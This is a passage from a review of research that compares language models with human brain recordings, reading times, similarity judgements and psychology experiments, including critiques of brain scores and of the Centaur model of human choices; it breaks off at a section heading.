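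The effect of model size also differs from that in reading-time studies, where larger models generally do worse. One reason may be that those studies use surprisal, which depends only on a model's output, while brain scores use its internal activity. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* found that larger models also do worse on brain data when the predictor is surprisal. A larger model may therefore contain more information useful for predicting brain activity, even though its word probabilities are less like a person's expectations.

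### Grammar and knowledge during training

Comparing one model with itself at different points in training avoids many of the differences between models. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues did this in *From language to cognition* (2025). According to the summary of their results in Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), brain scores rose first, then formal competence, such as grammar, and finally functional competence, such as reasoning.

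In most people, language depends more on the left half of the brain than the right, as doctors have known since the 19th century from patients with brain injuries. Early studies with language models were puzzling because the models predicted activity in both halves about equally well. In 2024, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that larger and better-trained models predict the left half better than the right. In a later study, they investigated what a model has to learn for this difference to appear.

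They used ten saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens of training. The brain data were recordings of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*, averaged into one typical listener. For each copy, they computed the average correlation in the left half minus that in the right, and gave the model a series of tests:

- BLiMP and Zorro, two sets of minimal pairs, and a check of whether the model's own writing was grammatical, all measured formal competence.
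- Two other sets of pairs tested arithmetic and the matching of brackets.
- Four standard benchmarks tested school mathematics, science questions, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to.

Most of these measures follow an S-shaped curve during training, so the researchers fitted the same formula to each:

*y* = *y*_min + (*y*_max − *y*_min) / (1 + exp(−β(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *x* is the logarithm of the number of training tokens, *x*₀ is the midpoint of the rise and β is its steepness. Two abilities that develop together should have similar values of *x*₀ and β.

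The advantage in predicting the left half of the brain appeared at around 10 billion tokens, and it rose at about the same time and about as steeply as the scores on the grammar tests. The model learned to match brackets much earlier, and its reasoning and knowledge scores rose later. Two Pythia models showed a similar pattern on the minimal pairs. OLMo-2's training data contained much less French and Chinese, so it learned the grammar of those languages later, and the left-half advantage for French and Chinese listeners also appeared later.

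The delay in French and Chinese makes a coincidence less likely, although other things a model learns about a language at the same time could also be responsible. The result concerns the difference in brain score between the two halves of the brain, not the overall brain score. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier cite Kauf and colleagues (2024), who found that changing the meaning of a sentence's words affected brain scores more than changing its grammar did.

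If brain fit mostly depends on formal competence, current progress on benchmarks should improve it little, since recent models had mastered ordinary grammar long before their latest gains in mathematics and reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.81 for MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, though model size may be confounding that result. Fit to reading times followed a different course, peaking at about two billion training tokens in the Pythia models, well before the left-right difference appeared in OLMo-2. A model can therefore improve on one human measure while getting worse on another.

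### Untrained models

Before training, a language model's connection strengths are random. Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained GPT-2 XL still averaged about 51% across the three sets of recordings. Models that scored higher before training also tended to score higher afterwards, with a correlation of 0.74. A large set of random numbers for each word, without the Transformer's structure, scored below 15%, so having many units was not enough. The researchers suggested that the Transformer design might itself be brain-like, much as evolution may have given the human brain a structure that makes language easy to learn.

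Pasquiou and colleagues also found that untrained models predicted brain activity better than chance, but in their data the Transformers did worst. An untrained LSTM and an untrained GloVe, which assigns each word a fixed list of random numbers, both reached an average correlation of about 0.063. They concluded that untrained models predict brain activity mostly because a word evokes a similar response each time it occurs. An untrained Transformer mixes each word with its context, which makes the repetition harder to detect. Training raised the correlation for every design, by about 0.045 for GPT-2 and BERT and 0.015 for GloVe.

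Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) offered a more damaging explanation in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, which reanalysed Schrimpf and colleagues' three sets of recordings. For the passages, they found that the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage (first to fourth) could account for practically everything that an untrained GPT-2 XL predicted. Idan Blank, a senior author of the reanalysis, was also a co-author of the 2021 study.

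An untrained model carries information about sentence length and position by accident. GPT-2 adds a distinct set of numbers for each position in the text, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar activity. One of its operations also turns random inputs with an average of zero into outputs with a positive average, so adding up the activity of all the words in a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence. Once the regression included length and position, the untrained model did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel. High scores for untrained models are therefore poor evidence that the Transformer design is brain-like.

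### How the choice of test sentences inflates brain scores

Feghhi and colleagues also found a problem with how earlier studies had divided the data. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so the measurements for neighbouring sentences are similar regardless of what the sentences mean. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. If the second and fourth sentences of a passage are in the training set and the third is in the test set, a regression can predict the measurements for the third well just by identifying which passage it belongs to. This is easy with a language model, because the model's activity is similar for sentences about the same topic.

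To measure the effect, the researchers built a predictor with no information about language. It gave each passage its own pattern of numbers, which changed gradually from one sentence to the next. When the data were randomly divided into training and test sets, this predictor beat GPT-2 XL in both reading experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. When the researchers instead kept each passage within one set, the layers that had done worst did best.

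Keeping passages together, they then tested how much of the trained model's success simple features could explain. The table shows the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that each set of features accounts for.

| Features in the regression | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + different vectors for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
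| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The word vectors in this table came from a Transformer, but GloVe vectors gave similar results. On the ECoG recordings, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained GPT-2 XL explained. Once the researchers tested GPT-2 XL on whole stories it had not seen, it did no better than a regression that always predicted the average.

These findings undermine the score of 100% and most of what people have inferred from it. The correlation of 0.44 between word prediction and brain scores comes from the same randomly divided data, so it is also weak evidence. Aw and colleagues used two of the same sets of recordings and, according to Feghhi and colleagues, divided the passages in the same way. The studies by Pasquiou and colleagues and by Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier avoid this particular problem by testing the regressions on whole ten-minute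 sections of the audiobook that were not used to fit them.

The reanalysis is consistent with trained models and brains having something in common. Word vectors capture a good deal about meaning, and a match in how two systems represent word meanings is a real likeness, though older and much simpler models have it too. The datasets are also small, and Feghhi and colleagues note that the gap between simple features and language models may be much larger with many hours of data from each person.

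### Whether context adds anything

A Transformer's main advantage over word vectors is that it represents a word differently in different contexts. If brain scores reflect a way of processing sentences that models and brains share, the Transformer should predict brain activity clearly better than word vectors do.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested this on brain recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with FastText, which gives each word a single vector. They divided the brain into 416 regions and tested each regression on a section of the audiobook they had not used to fit it.

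Both models predicted activity in many regions, and there was considerable overlap between the three languages. But FastText did as well as BERT or better in all three. Yang and colleagues also looked for three signs that BERT and the brain process language in a similar way:

- Some earlier studies had reported that a model's early layers best predict areas that handle sound, and its later layers areas that handle meaning. In the new study, most regions showed no significant difference between one layer and another. Where a region did have a preferred layer in one language, it was usually a different one in the other languages.
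- If prediction explains the match, layers that are better at predicting words should have higher brain scores, but surprisal fell steadily from layer to layer and brain scores did not follow it.
- If compression explains the match, brain scores should follow the number of dimensions that a layer effectively uses, but they didn't follow this either.

They concluded that brain scores mostly reflect information about words that every layer preserves, rather than a shared series of processing steps. This fits the reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues. The same objection doesn't apply to this study, because it kept whole sections of the recordings apart.

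The case against context is weaker than the comparison with FastText suggests, because FastText and BERT also differ in training data, vocabulary and much else. Yang and colleagues compared BERT's last layer with its input layer, which contains no context. The last layer explained variance that the input layer could not in 46 regions, while the reverse was true in none. BERT also processed only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, and *The Little Prince* has simple grammar and a straightforward plot. A listener following a complicated story would rely on much more context.

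Pasquiou and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison using the English version of the audiobook. They trained an LSTM, which uses context, and GloVe, which doesn't, on the same text with the same vocabulary. The LSTM predicted activity in core parts of the language network better than GloVe did. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2022 ECoG study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which vectors from GPT-2 predicted activity at more electrodes than GloVe vectors did. Since ECoG is fast enough to follow individual words, it may detect effects of context that fMRI blurs.

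Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to isolate what remains after removing the effects of both word meaning and word prediction. They used three small GPT-2 models and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The method has three steps:

1. They scramble the order of the words in the model's input. The words themselves stay the same, so any fall in the brain score must come from something other than the meanings of single words. It could come from worse word prediction or from the loss of meaning that depends on several words together, as in the difference between "Harry throws the broom" and "The broom throws Harry".
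2. They train a second copy of the model on other parts of the chapter, and stop when scrambling harms its word prediction as much as it harmed the original's.
3. They compare the falls in brain score. Since scrambling harmed word prediction equally in both copies, word prediction should not explain any difference between the two falls.

For example, suppose scrambling lowers the original model's correlation with brain activity from 0.10 to 0.07, a fall of 0.03, and the second copy's from 0.13 to 0.08, a fall of 0.05. The extra 0.02 in the second copy's fall would have to come from something else, such as meaning that depends on word order.

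Merlin and Toneva found such a remainder in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, on both sides of the brain. Many researchers associate these two areas with language. The argument assumes that brain scores rise linearly with word prediction, but the correlation between the two was 0.61 in their data, so other relationships are possible. The remainder also shrank in larger models, perhaps because one chapter is too little text to teach them much. The scrambled models still predicted activity in the language network, so a good part of the match doesn't depend on word order.

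### What changes with the training data

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether brain scores depend on what a model has learned or come only from sentence length, position or the number of units in the model. The three control models had the same kind of design and training goal as BERT, but had been trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences and had no training on human language. The brain data came from one of the two experiments that Schrimpf and colleagues used, in which six people read 243 sentences.

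The protein models showed no match with brain activity, whereas the best of 19 text-trained models scored 0.65 of the noise ceiling. The match remained when Parra reduced each person's roughly 200,000 voxel measurements to 50 numbers, so it wasn't a result of having so many dimensions. This is good evidence that a model has to learn something about language to score well.

It is less clear what that something is. The protein models lack both word meanings and grammar, so the result is compatible with the view that word meanings account for most of the text models' scores. Parra also found that removing the numbers that encode each word's position lowered scores by up to 0.4. Word order may matter, or the models may have been using position in the way Feghhi and colleagues described. If the five splits of the sentences, which appear random, separated neighbouring sentences within a passage,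 the text models could also have benefited from the slow fMRI signal, because they can detect a shared topic and a protein model cannot.

A comparison between languages is a more convincing control. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used the same recordings of *The Little Prince* in three languages. LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B have the same design and size, but about 90% of LLaMA's training text was English, while about 55% of Baichuan's was Chinese. XLM-R Large is a multilingual model less than a tenth their size. The table gives each model's correlation with brain activity as a share of the noise ceiling, which was between 0.23 and 0.25.

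| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R Large | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Each of the larger models best fits the brain recordings of people listening to its main training language. The Chinese recordings come from a different scanner and university than the English ones, but this can't explain why the ranking of two models reverses between languages, because both models are tested on the same recordings. Sentence length and the slowness of the signal are also the same for both. The reversal must come from something the models learned about each language, although that could again be mainly the meanings of words.

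The results for XLM-R also show that training data can matter more than size, despite the correlation of 0.95 between size and brain score. This small model, trained on all three languages, almost matches LLaMA-2's brain score on English and far exceeds it on Chinese and French.

Even with the same model and recordings, scores can vary widely between studies. For multilingual BERT on *The Little Prince*, Guo and colleagues report average correlations of 0.15 to 0.17 before dividing by the ceiling, while Yang and colleagues report averages below 0.04 in every large-scale brain network. At least part of the difference comes from which voxels and regions each study averages over. Comparing brain scores from different studies as if they were scores on one benchmark therefore makes little sense.

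Some defenders also point to experiments that use models to control brain activity. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tuckute and colleagues, who used a language model to find sentences that would raise or lower activity in people's language network. Successful control is stronger evidence than a correlation in existing data, because the researchers had to predict responses to sentences chosen to produce extreme activity. But it doesn't show which properties of those sentences the brain was responding to.

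### A reanalysis with stricter controls

In May 2026, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argued that a good prediction should not count as alignment unless it passes several further tests. The proposed procedure, called L-PACT, has four:

1. The model must predict brain activity better than simple features do, and better than the best of eight controls. These include random numbers with the same dimensions, the model's own activity shifted in time, and its activity for the same words in a different order.
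2. The model's pattern of similarity to different parts of the brain must resemble the pattern that parts of the brain show with one another.
3. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as surprisal or sentence boundaries, must harm predictions for the matching kind of brain activity more than for others.
4. The match must come close to how well brain recordings predict each other.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests, and Jia classified every apparent match as something the controls could explain. Many comparisons would have counted as successes under less demanding rules. For example, the model beat the simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons of predictions, but in each of those 196, at least one control did better than the model.

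Jia also ran positive controls, because a negative result means little if the method could never produce a positive one. The recordings were consistent enough to predict one another. Where suitable data existed, the procedure detected the start of words and changes in loudness. In one ECoG-like dataset, activity from one recording session passed the second test when used in place of the model, but recorded activity did not pass in another dataset that compared different people. An artificial signal that Jia added to simulated data passed all four tests.

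The coverage is narrow, since the six models are small, with the largest at 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 final comparisons come from a single MEG dataset. None of the three main datasets uses fMRI, the source of most of the disputed brain scores. The model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 comparisons of predictions. In most cases there was therefore hardly any match for the controls to explain, and the result may reflect these recordings and how they were processed more than it reflects language models. Jia presents the result as a limit on what this evidence supports, not as a conclusion about all models.

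The first test is also very strict. If a model and eight controls were equally good, the model would come first only one time in nine. Some of the controls also contain real information about language. Shuffled text, for example, still has the same words. Jia accepts that such controls may remove some genuine language-related structure, but reports that the conclusion holds after leaving out any single type of control or combining the controls differently.

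The positive controls don't show whether a second human brain would have passed all four tests. Only the simulated signal passed all four, and real brain activity replaced the model in only two of them.

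## Comparisons of benchmark scores with human judgements and cognitive tasks

Researchers can give people and models the same task and compare their answers. This lets them collect far more data than brain scanners allow. They can also test dozens of models and check whether those with high benchmark scores answer more like people.

### Judgements of similarity

Most people shown a lion, a tiger and a banjo will say that the banjo is the odd one out. Thousands of such judgements show which concepts a person or a model treats as similar. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare people with 77 open-weight models, which anyone can download and which range from 100 million to 42 billion parameters.

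1. The human data came from an earlier project, in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects. An algorithm had turned these into a map that places objects closer together the more similar people find them.
2. The researchers chose 128 of the objects and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to lion: banjo or car?"
3. Another algorithm turned each model's answers into a map with 30 dimensions.
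4. The researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled each model's map to match the human one as closely as possible.

The score for likeness to people is

*R*² = 1 − (squared distances left between the two maps) / (squared distances of the human points from their centre)

For example, if the squared distances of the human points from their centre add up to 100, and the squared distances between corresponding points on the two maps add up to 40 after matching, the score is 0.6.

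Studdiford and colleagues then compared these scores with the models' results on six benchmarks. The last column gives the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in likeness that each benchmark accounts for.

| Benchmark | Correlation with likeness | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 0.74 | 55% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.71 | 50% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.68 | 46% |
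| Math | 0.61 | 37% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.36 | 13% |

The sixth benchmark, a set of hard science questions called GPQA, fell between these extremes. Even BIG-Bench Hard leaves 45% of the variation unexplained. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 90.9 on it, but some open models with much lower scores had more human-like maps. FastText, the simple word vectors that rivalled BERT at predicting brain activity, also did well. A model therefore doesn't need advanced abilities to group objects roughly as people do.

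Model size, which tends to go with better benchmark scores, had a correlation of 0.45 with how human-like a model's map was. But size made no significant difference once the researchers considered all the models' features together. Instruction tuning then mattered most, and wider layers and the ability to take in longer text also helped. The results were similar for 213 emotion words.

This differs markedly from the reading-time studies, where instruction tuning did not help. One reason may be that models have to answer questions in this test, so a base model with human-like concepts could still give erratic answers that distort its map. The correlation with IFEval is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The type of further training also seemed to matter. In the few model families with suitable saved copies, human-likeness rose after training on example answers and on human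 preferences, but changed less after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Thirteen psychology experiments

A similarity test can't show whether models make the same mistakes as people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 classic psychology experiments to text, ran them on 54 open-weight models with up to 141 billion parameters, and compared the results with published human data from the original experiments.

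| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats nine digits in order | 33% | 75% |
| Repeats three digits backwards | 96% | 61% |
| Extra errors naming a colour when the word is a different colour (Stroop task) | 5 points | 37 points |
| Responds when the signal means "don't respond" (go/no-go task) | 21% | 25% |
| Answers correctly about a character's false belief | 98% | 77% |

In the Stroop task, people and models are both worse at naming a word's colour when the word names a different colour. Researchers who compared only the direction of the effect would count this as a similarity, even though the effect is about seven times as large in the models.

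The n-back task shows more clearly why an effect that runs in the same direction in people and models is weak evidence of human-likeness. In the 2-back version, letters appear one at a time, and participants say whether each one matches the letter two steps earlier. The second G in "G, V, G" is a match. The second G in "G, V, K, G" is a lure, because G appeared three steps earlier, not two. People wrongly accept lures more often than other non-matching letters, and so do the models.

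An effect can go in only two directions, so a model that works quite differently from people has about an even chance of matching it. By Bayes' rule, even if a human-like model were certain to match, a match could then only double the odds that the model is human-like. A probability of 10% would rise to 18%. The lure effect is worth even less, because any system that reacts to repeated letters is likely to show it. Suppose a program says "match" whenever a letter has appeared in the last few steps, and otherwise says it 30% of the time at random. These figures are invented:

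| Says "match" to | Matches | Lures | Other letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 80% | 40% | 7% |
| The program | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Both show a lure effect, but the program never checks whether a letter is in the right position. The real models had a similar problem. They wrongly accepted 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. People accepted true matches 37 percentage points more often than lures, while the difference for the models was 5 points. Most of the models were barely doing the task, and only the three that reason at length before answering distinguished matches from lures better than people did.

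Larger models did better overall, but they were not consistently closer to people. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters that answered without such reasoning showed a Stroop effect close to the human size, but they still had an excess of false alarms on the n-back task. On another task, they were less like people because they performed better. None of the nine responded to a "don't respond" signal, a mistake that people make about a fifth of the time.

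Some of these differences come from how the researchers adapted the experiments. Earlier letters and word lists stayed in the models' input, and there was no time pressure. The models could therefore recall words without remembering them in the ordinary sense, and they recalled 13.5 of 16 on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. Nobody gave the text versions to people, so the study can't separate the effects of the format from differences between people and models.

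Results can also depend on how researchers obtain an answer, as they did with judgements of grammar. Hou and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their answers to general-knowledge questions. Correct answers received higher confidence ratings than wrong ones 71% of the time for people but only 57% for models, with ties counting as half and chance at 50%. In the 41 models where the probabilities of the two possible answers could be reliably compared, the same measure based on those probabilities was 76%, slightly better than people. The models' output probabilities therefore carried information about which answers were likely to be right that their stated confidence mostly didn't reflect.

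### A game in which accuracy means agreeing with people

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) found that language models' accuracy and likeness to people rose together in a test of pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means. The test was a party game in which one player gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold, and the other guesses the number. For the clue "early winter", the target was 70 and people's average guess was 76.3.

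The researchers collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues and gave the same clues to models from several families, including Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.1. Within each family of open models, larger models guessed closer to the target. The best model's guesses in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses.

This task probably differs mainly because people determine the right answer. On the n-back task, the answer depends only on the letters, so a perfect model makes none of the errors people make. In the game, the target is what a human speaker meant, and the researchers kept only the clue that worked best with human guessers. The average human guess is therefore usually near the target, so an accurate model's guesses are usually near the human average too. For "early winter", a model that comes within 5 points of the target can't be more than 11.3 points from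 the human average.

In the game, people's guesses varied more than the models', which clustered around a few values, so likeness in one respect doesn't guarantee likeness in others. In the sentence-completion results, by contrast, base models spread their predictions more widely than people did. The difference may be partly because the models in the game were instruction-tuned. The spread of 40 people's guesses also includes differences between people, so a single person might be as certain as a model.

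Models were less successful at giving clues. People's guesses were off by an average of 15.5 points with clues from Qwen3 32B and 9.0 with clues written by people. The error fell to 11.6 when the model wrote out its reasoning and the researchers then chose among its clues by calculating how a listener would interpret each one. But when Qwen did the guessing, these selected clues led to smaller errors than the human ones (6.8 points against 9.9), so a test that used Qwen as the judge would have ranked the two sets of clues in the wrong order.

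### Centaur's predictions

Researchers can train language models directly on human behaviour to make them more human-like. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101. This dataset contains 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers trained Centaur to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened in the session so far.

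They scored models by the average surprisal of people's choices. The table shows this as the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the choice a person made. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
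| A familiar experiment with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model for comparison. It also helped predict how long people took to respond. In *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, an article in The New York Times, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved, said that it was the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

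The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Centaur could adapt to a person's habits because its input included that person's earlier choices.

### What happened when critics changed the instructions

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even without a description of the task. The paper attributed much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

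Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it had predicted best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they left only the person's past choices, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. A model that followed the command would have made very poor predictions, but Centaur again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

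The last test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do next, and the text still showed that the person did not press J every time. Ignoring the command was therefore the right way to predict that person's choices. The results with choices alone are harder to dismiss, but Centaur did best on every task when its input was intact, so it was using more than past choices.

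Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, made the same point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but he thought the critics had still shifted the burden of proof. The Centaur researchers had not answered Live Science's questions before it published the article.

The most detailed reply is *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), which trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested them with different parts of the input removed. One condition kept the person's choices and the format of the text, but replaced details such as "a big black square" and "the correct category is R" with generic placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, by the researchers' measure, and made their predictions worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't account for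 the models' success. The result is for these smaller models, not Centaur itself, but they learned from the same data in much the same way.

Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly mattered for familiar experiments. With suitable settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. In 18 new experiments, however, larger models were clearly better. A more capable starting model seems to help predict people's behaviour, mainly in situations it has not been tuned on.

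### Predicting, simulating and explaining

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays more often until the 50th choice, and the second pays more often after that. The person notices and switches at the 55th choice. A rule that always predicts the same choice as last time is right 98 times out of 99, but it never switches when it makes the choices itself.

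Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem with Centaur. It predicted choices in this kind of task better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning formula, not from people, which makes this test less direct. A second test, on another gambling task, did use human data. People explore more in that task when they have more choices left, but Centaur's own choices did not show this pattern.

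Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same task, finding that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. They compared total rewards and a parameter for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often the better option was chosen as the session went on. The findings can differ because a model can earn a human-like total without making its choices in a human-like order.

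Other failures appear outside the range of the training data. Bowers (2025) reported that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It had predicted people's accuracy on shorter lists well, but nothing in its design gives it a human memory limit.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that psychologists would have learned little about the mind even if Centaur had behaved like a person in such tests. Shah and Varma, by contrast, writing about language models in general, consider prediction more important than explanation, provided that a model's pattern of performance matches people's. That condition is demanding, and Centaur meets it only in some experiments.

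Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that models like Centaur are not theories, because they specify no mechanism. They see such models as estimates of the noise ceiling, which psychologists can use to judge how much more of people's behaviour a better theory could explain.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to study how people choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted people's choices better than three existing theories but much worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted but the rule had not, and found that people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

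They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts. If the experts' ratings count for 1, 0.63, 0.44 and 0.34 points, in order of reliability, a product that only the first expert likes gets 1 point and one that only the third and fourth like gets 0.78. The formula therefore favours the first product, even though fewer experts like it. The revised formula fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. It also gives a possible explanation of those choices, which Centaur's 70 billion parameters do not.

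In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, developed theories from the results, and tested those theories in ten experiments with real people. The study reports that such theories can also apply to people. Centaur can therefore help find explanations even where its simulations are imperfect, as long as researchers check the theories against human data.

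## Experiments that make models more or less human-like

Training on people's choices made Centaur better at predicting them than the Llama model it started from. Researchers can use the same kind of training to see how a model's task performance changes with its fit to human data.

Comparisons between existing models can't show whether human-likeness affects task performance, because those models also differ in size, training text and design. For example, models with higher MMLU scores tend to have higher brain scores, but so do larger models. In an experiment, researchers change how well a single model fits some human measure, keeping its size, design and original training text the same, and then test it on tasks. Any further training can also change the model in unintended ways, so the conclusions depend heavily on what the researchers compare the altered model with.

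Two experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other. In one, models that became better at predicting reading times got worse at language tasks. In the other, models that became worse at predicting brain activity also got worse at language tasks.

### Training GPT-2 to predict reading times

Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, trained GPT-2 directly on eye-tracking data. Each training step works roughly as follows.

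1. GPT-2 processes a sentence, which gives a surprisal for every word.
2. A regression finds the best prediction of the words' reading times from their surprisal, frequency and length.
3. The program adjusts GPT-2's connection strengths slightly, in the direction that would have made the regression's error smaller.

Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

−(1/*N*) Σ (timeₙ − predicted timeₙ)² − λ · KL(original ‖ tuned)

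The first part is the negative of the regression's mean squared error. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the main experiment λ was zero, so the model could change freely. Kiegeland and colleagues also tried values up to 500, which are large because the errors, in squared milliseconds, run into the thousands.

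The two parts often conflict. Suppose GPT-2 gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit of surprisal, but people slow down as if its surprisal were 6 bits. To match this slowdown, training has to lower the probability to 1/64. If all other words share the freed probability in proportion, the divergence at this point in the text is about 2 bits. Perplexity also gets worse, because "Tupelo" is the actual next word.

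The experiment used three versions of GPT-2, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and three collections of eye movements, Dundee, Provo and ZuCo. ZuCo's participants read sentences from Wikipedia and film reviews. The researchers trained the models on each collection and tested them on all three, always on text kept out of training. The training sets were tiny, with about 20,900 words from Dundee, 7,800 from ZuCo and 1,100 from Provo.

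Fit to gaze durations improved by 2.0% to 81.4% in all 27 combinations of model, training data and test data. The table shows averages of these gains and of the smaller gains with the strongest penalty.

| GPT-2 version | Tested on the same collection | Tested on another collection | Same collection, with penalty | Another collection, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 43% | 18% | 28% | 15% |
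| Medium | 30% | 11% | 22% | 8% |
| Large | 61% | 20% | 27% | 15% |

Before tuning, the small version fitted best on every collection, as expected from the reversal with scale. Tuning on Dundee raised the large version's fit there from 0.0063 to 0.0098 per word, well above the small version's original 0.0078. A little training on human data can therefore correct a large model's poor fit.

The percentages are somewhat too high, because each is the best result from repeated tests during training, chosen using the test data. The researchers also tuned the models on random reading times. This usually made the fit worse, but the best results were still up to 9.1% above the starting point. Six of the 27 gains from real reading times were no larger than that, all in tests on another collection. The gains within a collection were all above 15%, so luck can't explain them, but they may partly reflect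 the habits of particular readers or the style of particular texts.

Perplexity generally rose as the fit to reading times improved, and a stronger penalty reduced both changes. Accuracy fell slightly on the minimal pairs of BLiMP and on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read the whole passage. The researchers also had the models continue 500 three-word openings from news articles. After tuning on Dundee, the large version repeated itself more, and the share of distinct words in its continuations fell from 85% to 67%. With the penalty, the share was 82%.

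These are the "downstream NLP tasks" on which the paper reports worse performance. None of them involves answering questions, following instructions or solving problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about the abilities that current benchmarks measure.

In earlier studies, models with lower perplexity fitted reading times worse, but the models also differed in other ways. In this experiment, the researchers improved the models' fit to reading times and perplexity got worse. This supports a real conflict between the two, at least for models that already predict text better than people do. The slight loss on BLiMP is harder to interpret. Kiegeland and colleagues report how well the models tuned on random times fitted real reading times, but not how those models scored on BLiMP. Training on meaningless numbers might have lowered their scores just as much.

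It is also uncertain how closely the tuned models' predictions came to match readers' expectations. During tuning, the weight on surprisal in the regressions tended to rise, while the weight on word length tended to fall. The models may have begun to assign lower probabilities to long words, which would help predict reading times without capturing what readers expect.

### Training models to lose their brain fit

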